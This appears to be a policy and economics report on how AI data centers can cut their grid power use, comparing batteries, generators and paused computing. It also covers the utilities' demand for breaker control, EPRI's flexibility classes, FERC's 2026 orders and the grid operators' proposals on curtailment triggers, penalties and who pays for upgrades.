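Developers who bring their own power show how much speed is worth to them. Newkirk and colleagues compared a grid connection with off-grid solar, batteries and gas plants for a site with 100,000 GPUs. Grid power was generally cheaper when they counted only the cost of energy. In West Texas, for example, the cheaper of two solar and battery designs cost $270 per MWh, compared with $55 for grid power in Houston. Once they added the value of computing lost while waiting for power, solar and batteries became the cheapest option in 85% of locations, or about 55% if gas plants took three years instead of four. They estimated grid delays from power plants' waiting times, which may differ from data centers'. They also didn't model a flexible grid connection, which could be better than both options if it were as fast as building solar and as cheap as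 the grid.

Their results also suggest that owners should accept some lost hours. Raising an off-grid site's availability from 90% to 99% of hours was worth about $200 per MWh in computing, which justified the cost of the extra equipment almost everywhere, but the cost of going to 99.9% wasn't justified anywhere. A company following this logic would accept losing up to 1% of its hours rather than pay for more equipment, so it would have little reason to refuse a curtailment rate of 0.5%.

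### Batteries and generators as substitutes

An operator can also cut its grid draw without reducing its computing, by using batteries or diesel generators. The table gives the yearly cost of cutting grid draw by 1 MW, either in 22 two-hour events (a curtailment rate of 0.5%) or in one three-day event. It assumes that a battery costs $300 per kWh of storage, a diesel generator costs $1,000 per kW, and each costs the owner 10% of its purchase price per year. Diesel fuel is assumed to cost $300 per MWh generated. These round figures are illustrative and leave out the small cost of recharging the battery.

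| Method | 22 two-hour events | One three-day event |
|---|---|---|
| Stop computing worth $2,000 per MWh | $88,000 | $144,000 |
| Stop computing worth $4,300 per MWh | $189,000 | $310,000 |
| Buy a battery | $60,000 | $2,160,000 |
| Buy a generator | $113,000 | $122,000 |
| Run a generator the site already has | $13,000 | $22,000 |

For two-hour events, a battery costs less than stopping even the older chips. For a three-day event, it costs 15 times as much, because the owner has to buy 72 MWh of storage for each MW. A generator costs almost the same in both cases, because a longer event adds only fuel costs. Most data centers already have backup generators, and where permits allow their use during grid events, they are cheaper than any other method in the table.

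Stopping work makes the most sense when events are rare. At $2,000 per MWh, it is cheaper than the two-hour battery for up to 30 hours a year and a new generator for up to about 59. For B200s at November's prices, those limits fall to about 14 and 25 hours. Koala, a site in the PJM study, faced seven hours of line-related cuts a year, so slowing its chips would be cheaper than buying equipment. A site facing the 177 hours in the Duke study would probably buy equipment to cover most of the cut and stop only low-value work.

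Evolved Energy Research's *What Data Center Flexibility Really Costs*, which modeled California's grid, found that emergency diesel generators are the cheapest way to cover a small number of peak hours, because they cost little to buy even though their fuel is expensive. Batteries are costly if used only for rare curtailments, but they can pay for themselves where electricity prices vary enough during the day for the owner to charge when power is cheap and discharge at the peak. Costs also rise as more flexible data centers join the same grid, because each site then has to cover more hours.

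Long shortages drive up battery costs. Two of the off-grid sites that Newkirk and colleagues studied, one in Colorado and one in foggy northern California, receive about the same amount of sunlight over a year. Solar and battery power cost $210 per MWh in Colorado and $610 in California, because the California site's worst five days are much darker and its owner has to build enough capacity to cover them.

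### What delay costs customers and training runs

Customers with uptime guarantees are the most expensive to interrupt. *Data Center Flexibility* notes that many large cloud companies promise 99.99% availability, which allows about 52 minutes of downtime a year. A curtailment rate of 0.5% equals almost 44 hours of complete shutdown a year, so the operator would have to move these customers' work or run it on other power. The paper also says that missing a single agreement can lead to losses on the order of millions of dollars per MW per month. A MW of computing rents for about $1.5 million to $3.7 million a month at the values above, so losses that large would take most or all of a site's income, which is plausible only if customers leave for good.

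Published estimates for training include the cost of the chips' time but not the cost of delaying the model. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* lists effects on workload performance among the costs that can keep data centers out of demand response, but gives no price for them. Newkirk and colleagues name lost competitive position as a cost of waiting, but value the wait at the chips' rental price.

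At $3 per GPU-hour, pausing a run on 100,000 GPUs costs $300,000 an hour. A three-month run that loses 0.5% of its time finishes about 11 hours late. If the whole year's curtailment fell within those three months, the run would finish almost two days late and lose about $13 million of computing. New diesel generators for the whole 131 MW site would cost about $15 million a year, including fuel. If releasing its model two days earlier were worth more to a company than the $2 million difference, it would buy the generators and keep training, and the grid's relief would come from the generators instead of from reduced computing.

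## What operators, utilities and regulators say they will accept

By late 2026, data center companies and utilities disagreed more about who would control cuts to a site's grid power than about whether sites should sometimes accept them. The companies wanted to choose which work to slow, while utilities wanted a way to enforce the cut even if a company refused.

### What operators would give up

Steven Carlini is the chief advocate for AI and data centers at Schneider Electric, which sells power equipment. In interviews that Utility Dive published after federal regulators acted in June 2026, Carlini said data centers can slow, cap or shift their work, "but it's questionable whether they want to do it". Carlini expected operators to accept running 80% of a data center if the alternative were running none of it.

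This is a prediction about Schneider's customers, and it doesn't commit any of them. It also implies a fairly small cut, because a site that keeps 80% of its computing cuts its power by about 20%. That is slightly less than the cluster in Phoenix did and far less than the 90% that Johnson and colleagues found most regions would need in their worst hours.

TeraWulf is building a 750 MW AI data center, Mariner Lake, for two tenants, Core42 and Fluidstack. James Kacergis, a senior vice president at the company, told Utility Dive that a customer who wants grid power at scale "cannot have 100% of the hours", and that if one large cloud company won't work with its utility, a competitor will. But he said it was not yet clear how deep or how long a cut customers would accept, because the market is so new.

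TeraWulf can open its buildings sooner if its tenants agree to flexible terms, but the tenants' work would slow down. A landlord that can't pause a tenant's training run has to write the power cuts into the lease or make up the lost power with batteries and generators.

Advisers to the industry expect utilities to favor customers who make firm commitments. Mona Dajani, an energy lawyer at Cooley, told Utility Dive that projects with "credible, measurable, and contractually defined flexibility" may get better treatment where power is short. In *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, Savalia (2026) predicted in July that customers who come prepared to be flexible will get power faster.

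### Who controls the breaker

Silicon Valley Power serves 58 data centers in a 20-square-mile territory. It is prepared to offer a data center a faster connection and more capacity if the utility has "100% control of the loadside breaker", the switch that can disconnect the site. Chris Karwick, the utility's chief operating officer, told Utility Dive that this control, which he called a "safety net", is "non-negotiable" and would be part of the interconnection agreement.

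The breaker would back up the software requests that the utility is testing in its pilot with Nvidia. If the utility asked a 100 MW site to cut 25 MW and the site didn't respond, the utility could disconnect it. This would be more precise than disconnecting a whole feeder, but the site would still lose all 100 MW unless its batteries and generators took over.

Anuja Ratnayake, who leads EPRI's DCFlex program, said data centers find such an arrangement "a really hard concept" to accept, since it takes the decision out of their hands. Ratnayake thinks data centers need to reduce their power more gradually because a sudden cut puts highly sensitive hardware at risk, and that hardware is probably worth much more than many of the power system's assets.

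Disconnecting a training run would likely cost more in damaged hardware than in lost work. A run on 100,000 GPUs with hourly checkpoints would lose about $150,000 of computing on average. If the disconnection also ruined 1% of the chips, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $30 million.

Ratnayake also said that utilities insist on control because their experience with demand response has taught them that they can't always depend on voluntary reductions, as PJM found during Winter Storm Elliott. Isaac Barrow of Portland General Electric, who considers bill credits too weak an incentive, said that any agreement for an accelerated connection must guarantee "visibility" and "dispatchability", meaning that the utility can see the site's demand and direct it. Barrow didn't ask for control of the breaker, so a software link with strong contract terms might satisfy his utility, though it wouldn't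 satisfy Santa Clara.

Emerald AI's position lies between the two sides. Mansi Shah said that utilities "retain full dispatch authority", but also that data centers set "hard floors" that protect critical work under all circumstances. Those statements conflict if the utility controls the site's breaker, because it can cut power below any floor. They are compatible only if the contract states the floor and limits use of the breaker to defined cases, such as when a site ignores a request or a grid emergency threatens other customers.

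Sivaram's standard for the alliance, that flexibility should be "verifiable and enforceable", doesn't settle the dispute. A meter can verify a cut, but a utility could enforce one either by fining the operator or by disconnecting it. An operator facing only a fine can pay it and keep computing. That may be acceptable when a region is slightly short of generation and can buy power elsewhere. But a fine charged the following month doesn't protect an overloaded transformer, which will fail that afternoon if the load isn't cut.

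### When gigawatts leave the grid at once

Utilities have their own reason to use a breaker sparingly. Ratnayake told Utility Dive that when a gigawatt-scale data center goes offline instantly, it creates "a whole host of other system issues". Power plants keep generating the electricity the data center was using, so voltage and frequency rise until the plants reduce their output.

In a similar event in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026, data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW switched to their own generators without warning after a routine disturbance on the transmission network. PJM (2026) called it the largest such transfer in its history and said it affected voltage, frequency and power flows across the whole Eastern Interconnection, the grid that serves the eastern half of the continent. Operators managed the event safely. The lost demand equaled almost two fifths of the roughly 10 GW of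 large computing load that PJM serves.

No utility had asked for that cut, and it involved no change to computing. But if a utility opened the breakers of many large sites in the same second, the effect on the grid would be the same. Utilities that control breakers would therefore need to disconnect sites in stages, or ask them to reduce power gradually beforehand.

PJM responded by proposing rules that would require data centers to ride through such disturbances. It filed them with federal regulators on 16 November and wants them to take effect on 16 January 2027. They would cover computing sites of 50 MW or more. New sites would have to show that they comply before they connect, and existing ones would have at least a year. MISO is also writing rules for data centers. Howland (2026) reports in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal* that MISO defines a separate class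 of "computational loads", which are sites above 50 MW with at least 25 MW of computing equipment.

A flexible data center therefore has to stay connected when the grid is briefly disturbed and cut its demand promptly when the operator asks. The alliance's principles cover both duties, but a site could meet one without meeting the other. For example, software that pauses training jobs does not stop a backup power system from disconnecting the building when the voltage dips.

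### EPRI's five classes of flexibility

Utilities and data centers also need a common way to describe what a site can do. In March 2026, EPRI released a framework called Flex MOSAIC, which rates a site by its performance and ignores the technology behind it. The characteristics are how much notice the site needs, how long it can hold a cut, how often it can repeat it, how deep the cut is, how fast power changes, and how much of the time the site is available to respond. EPRI groups these into five classes, each matched to a problem on the grid:

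| Class | Grid problem | Closest test of computing alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rare, extreme stress | Oregon: more than 25% for at least six hours on three consecutive days |
| B | Daily or weekly peaks | Phoenix: 25% for three hours |
| C | Long-lasting energy shortages | Oregon: a response through a 24-hour emergency |
| D | Sudden swings in supply or demand | London: about 30% in 40 seconds |
| E | Unstable frequency | One server with eight GPUs followed PJM's balancing signals |

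The tests in the last column are only rough matches, since a short demonstration can't show that a site will respond every week for years. According to Utility Dive, EPRI finds that classes D and E are the most valuable to the grid when they relieve an overloaded line or a local drop in voltage. Class E has the least evidence from computing, and faster-acting batteries have a clear advantage there.

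The characteristics decide whether a planner can count a cut as a substitute for equipment. Suppose a line overloads whenever a neighboring line fails. The utility needs 100 MW of relief within ten minutes, for up to four hours, as often as ten times a year. Four sites make offers:

| Offer | Relief the planner can count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 40 MW with an hour's notice | 0 MW | The line overheats before the cut begins |
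| 25 MW within five minutes, for four hours, whenever needed | 25 MW | It meets every condition |
| A battery that supplies 100 MW for two hours, whenever needed | 50 MW | Its 200 MWh has to last four hours |
| 60 MW within five minutes, but only five times a year | 0 MW | The site may already have used its five events |

If the region were instead short of generation on hot afternoons, the 40 MW offer could count in full, provided the site could hold the cut long enough. The same offer can therefore replace a power plant but not a power line. A single percentage, such as a 25% cut, is too little information to judge whether an offer can replace either one.

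More than 50 organizations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, NERC, MISO and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), have signed an open letter supporting the framework. They have agreed on a vocabulary but have not agreed to deliver a particular class. A class A rating wouldn't show whether a site paused its training jobs or started its generators.

The results may matter more to state regulators. Ann Rendahl, a Washington state commissioner and president of the national association of utility regulators, told Utility Dive that EPRI's work contradicts the claim that data centers can't be flexible. Rendahl expects it to let states require developers to consider flexibility seriously.

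### The federal orders of June 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission. On 18 June 2026 it ordered PJM, MISO, SPP and the grid operators of California, New York and New England each to justify its existing tariff or propose a better one within 60 days. A tariff is the rulebook that sets the terms and prices of service. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) traces the orders largely to a rulemaking that the Secretary of Energy started in October 2025.

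FERC asked for changes in five areas: faster applications and studies, protection against cost shifting, rules for data centers built beside power plants, joint studies of new plants and the large customers near them, and new transmission services for flexible customers. Its order to PJM suggests defining a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 MW at one site (FERC, 2026).

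The request for new services comes closest to what the alliance wants. According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, FERC reasoned that service should reflect the "operational reality" that some large customers are willing and able to limit their use of the grid. FERC told the grid operators to consider services for customers who can curtail their use, and interim service for customers waiting for upgrades.

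The orders don't guarantee faster connections. The law firm Steptoe points out that FERC's findings against the existing tariffs are preliminary. FERC acted through the grid operators, which let it avoid a dispute over whether it has authority over every large connection. But Commissioner David LaCerte promised that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

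The orders also don't cover much of the country. Utilities outside the six regions were only encouraged to make similar changes, according to the energy research group RMI. One of these utilities is Southern Company, which accounts for 8 GW of the headroom in the Duke study.

Two other decisions show what FERC will accept. In early June it approved a new SPP service that connects large customers quickly but lets SPP cut their service when the grid is tight (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves SPP non-firm, large-load transmission service*). In October it rejected most of a PJM plan to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation, on the grounds that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). Customers choose SPP's service to connect faster, whereas PJM would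 have imposed curtailment on a whole category of customers. The alliance's proposal is also voluntary, so the October ruling doesn't suggest that FERC would reject it.

### What the grid operators proposed in November

FERC extended its deadlines, and all six grid operators filed proposals between 13 and 19 November. Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investment newsletter that draws on an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, compares their terms. Four of them would cut "non-firm" customers, who have no guarantee of power in every hour, when the price of electricity reaches a set level:

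| Grid operator | Price that triggers a cut, per MWh |
|---|---|
| SPP | $25 |
| MISO | $100 |
| New York | $200 |
| New England | $250 |

All four prices are far below the value of AI computing, so the triggers would cut data centers that would otherwise keep running.

The trigger price matters greatly to the operator. If SPP applies its $25 trigger to ordinary wholesale prices, which averaged about $40 in the scheduling simulation described earlier, a non-firm site could face cuts in many normal hours. If prices exceeded the trigger 30% of the time and the site had to shut down completely each time, curtailment would cancel out the operating time gained by connecting a month early within about three months, compared with 17 years at a curtailment rate of 0.5%. Few AI companies would accept that without their own power supply. A $250 trigger is likely to mean far fewer hours of cuts. Headwaters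 Wire's *ISO New England files FERC proposal for large loads like data centers* (2026) adds that New England may cut a site only partly, and that its process would begin in June 2027.

PJM proposed a different approach, with three services open to any large customer that qualifies. They differ in how much grid capacity they could save:

- Interim service lets a site connect before the utility finishes its upgrades, on condition that it accepts curtailment until then. The utility still builds the upgrades, so the site's flexibility buys time and saves no capacity in the long run.
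- "Firm contract demand" is a fixed amount of guaranteed power. Mondaq gives the example of a 1,000 MW site with 900 MW of its own generation that buys just 100 MW of firm service. The grid never has to provide the other 900 MW, but the saving comes from the power plant and not from computing.
- "Non-firm contract demand" is power that PJM can interrupt, so the grid doesn't need firm capacity for it. A site that relies only on slowing its GPUs could buy just part of its power this way.

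PJM (2026) also wants to study new power plants and large customers together, which it says would shorten the process from two years to one. That wouldn't speed up power line construction, so a site in a congested area might still depend on the interim service for years.

FERC had not ruled on the November proposals by early December. PJM asked for a 60-day comment period and a decision within 120 days, which would be mid-March 2027. Miller (2026) objected in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that PJM's "mega queue" would slow both new power plants and new customers. Miller directs transmission policy at the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents the buyers who are supposed to benefit from faster connections.

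### What happens when a site fails to cut

PJM's proposal has the clearest penalties. Gayed reports that customers on the new services would have to cut their power use within five minutes of being told to. A customer that failed once would lose the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end its participation.

In an earlier case about data centers built beside power plants, PJM proposed a stricter rule that would disqualify a customer after a single failure. FERC declined, PJM told its members in July (PJM, 2026). FERC also recognized that PJM may need new software, because its operators still handle some of these curtailments by hand.

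A 120-day suspension should be enough to stop an operator from ignoring requests once its site is running, at least for operators who have no other source of power during the suspension. At $2,000 of computing per MWh, a four-hour cut costs $8,000 per MW. A suspension that leaves those megawatts idle for 120 days costs $5.8 million per MW, or 720 times as much.

The five-minute limit is also demanding, though not impossible to meet. The London cluster cut its power by 40% in about a minute. In Phoenix, the utilities asked for a decline over 15 minutes, which would be too slow for PJM. Large sites face a further difficulty, since a limit of 10 MW per minute, like the one Alberta may set, would let a site shed only 50 MW in five minutes. PJM intends to develop its own limits on how fast large sites can change their demand, and will have to make them compatible with the five-minute rule.

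A second failure is the harsher problem for an operator. Suppose a site receives 20 requests a year and fails one in 50 at random. Over five years it has roughly a 60% chance of failing at least twice, which would end its service if PJM never resets the count. The published tests of Emerald AI's software are too few to rule out that failure rate. A careful operator would therefore keep a battery or generator ready in case the software failed, even if it expected to meet most requests by slowing its computing. Strict penalties make flexible data centers more dependable, but they also push operators to install backup power.

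### Who pays for the upgrades

Flexibility can avoid some upgrades, but someone has to pay for the rest. FERC's June order found that PJM's tariff didn't do enough to keep large customers' costs from shifting to others, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). PJM's answer is to show states which transmission costs come from data centers, so that the states can decide whether to bill data centers for them.

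Other grid operators proposed firmer terms. MISO would charge a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee and make customers pay for their upgrades even if they never build the data center. SPP would cap what other customers in the region contribute at $500,000 per MW or $25 million, whichever is less. The $25 million cap applies to any site of 50 MW or more, so other customers could contribute up to $250,000 per MW for a 100 MW site but only $50,000 per MW for a 500 MW site.

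Canceled projects worry regulators because a utility may already have started building for them. In a rare filing with FERC, the US Energy Department urged continuous tracking of whether projects enter service or are delayed, reduced or canceled, to help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Being flexible wouldn't excuse a developer from these charges, because a site that promises to cut 25% and then never opens still leaves the utility with equipment built for the other 75%.

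The alliance wants the charges to reflect upgrades that flexibility avoids, and CSIS's *Power Access for AI* supports this by criticizing how grid studies treat batteries and generators beside a data center. The studies add up the worst-case demand of every part, as though the equipment couldn't offset the data center's use. They count a 100 MW data center with a battery that charges at 50 MW as a 150 MW customer, although its owner would never charge the battery during a shortage. Correcting this would lower the bill for sites that rely on such equipment, but not for sites that only slow their GPUs, because they have no battery to count.

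*Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US* (Martucci, 2026) lists the utility profit model among the obstacles to new rules for large customers, along with public opposition and shifting state policies. Many utilities earn a regulated return on what they build, so they miss out on profit when a new power line isn't needed.

### Texas

FERC's orders don't apply to ERCOT, but Texas has gone further than FERC by requiring new customers of 75 MW or more to have equipment that lets the utility curtail them when ERCOT orders emergency power cuts. Senate Bill 6, the 2025 law that set this requirement, also provides for using large sites' backup generators before such cuts are ordered, and for a program that pays large customers to reduce demand ahead of a shortage.

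A data center in Texas must be curtailable to connect to the grid, and agreeing to curtailment doesn't get it connected faster. A state can impose this condition on its own customers, but FERC objected that PJM's compulsory plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction. During a curtailment, the data center's operator may shut down its GPUs or run them on diesel.

Compulsory curtailment has not made it easy to connect data centers to the grid. Nexithon Technologies' *The fastest way to connect a data centre* (2026) reports that on 25 September Texas tightened an existing de facto pause on connecting them to ERCOT's grid. Emergency curtailment protects other customers from blackouts, but a new site still needs lines built to supply it on ordinary days.

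### Clear terms or special treatment

Some supporters of flexibility dislike the idea of a fast track. In *Data centers don't need special treatment to get power faster*, Madaeni (2026) argued in November that projects should have a clearer path to service if they make their demand more predictable, more controllable and financially secure. Madaeni runs Verse, which sells software for managing data centers' batteries, so would profit from rules that reward control.

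In practice, Madaeni's position is close to the alliance's, since Sivaram also wants faster connections only for sites that can prove and guarantee their cuts. Madaeni mainly adds a requirement for financial security. A developer with excellent software but no money behind the project could pass a flexibility test and still leave a utility with an unused substation. Madaeni's framing is also easier to defend to the public, because anyone who meets the terms can have the service, including a factory, and a utility doesn't have to explain why AI companies get connected ahead of others.

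*FERC Tells Grid Operators to Make it Easier to Connect Data Centers*, from the trade group Advanced Energy United, calls flexible operation one of several "promising compromises". But people involved in EPRI's program told Utility Dive that utilities and data centers still need a standardized, binding agreement. In April, EPRI agreed to work on standards with the Open Compute Project Foundation, which develops shared designs for data center hardware. EPRI plans to release program designs by the end of 2026.

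Joe Reele, a vice president at Schneider Electric, said regulators could speed this up by requiring every new data center to be able to adjust its power use. That might also require utilities and data centers to agree on a single digital platform. Reele admitted that "it is not an easy solution", because there are 50 state jurisdictions and many local ones, and many companies already use their own proprietary software.
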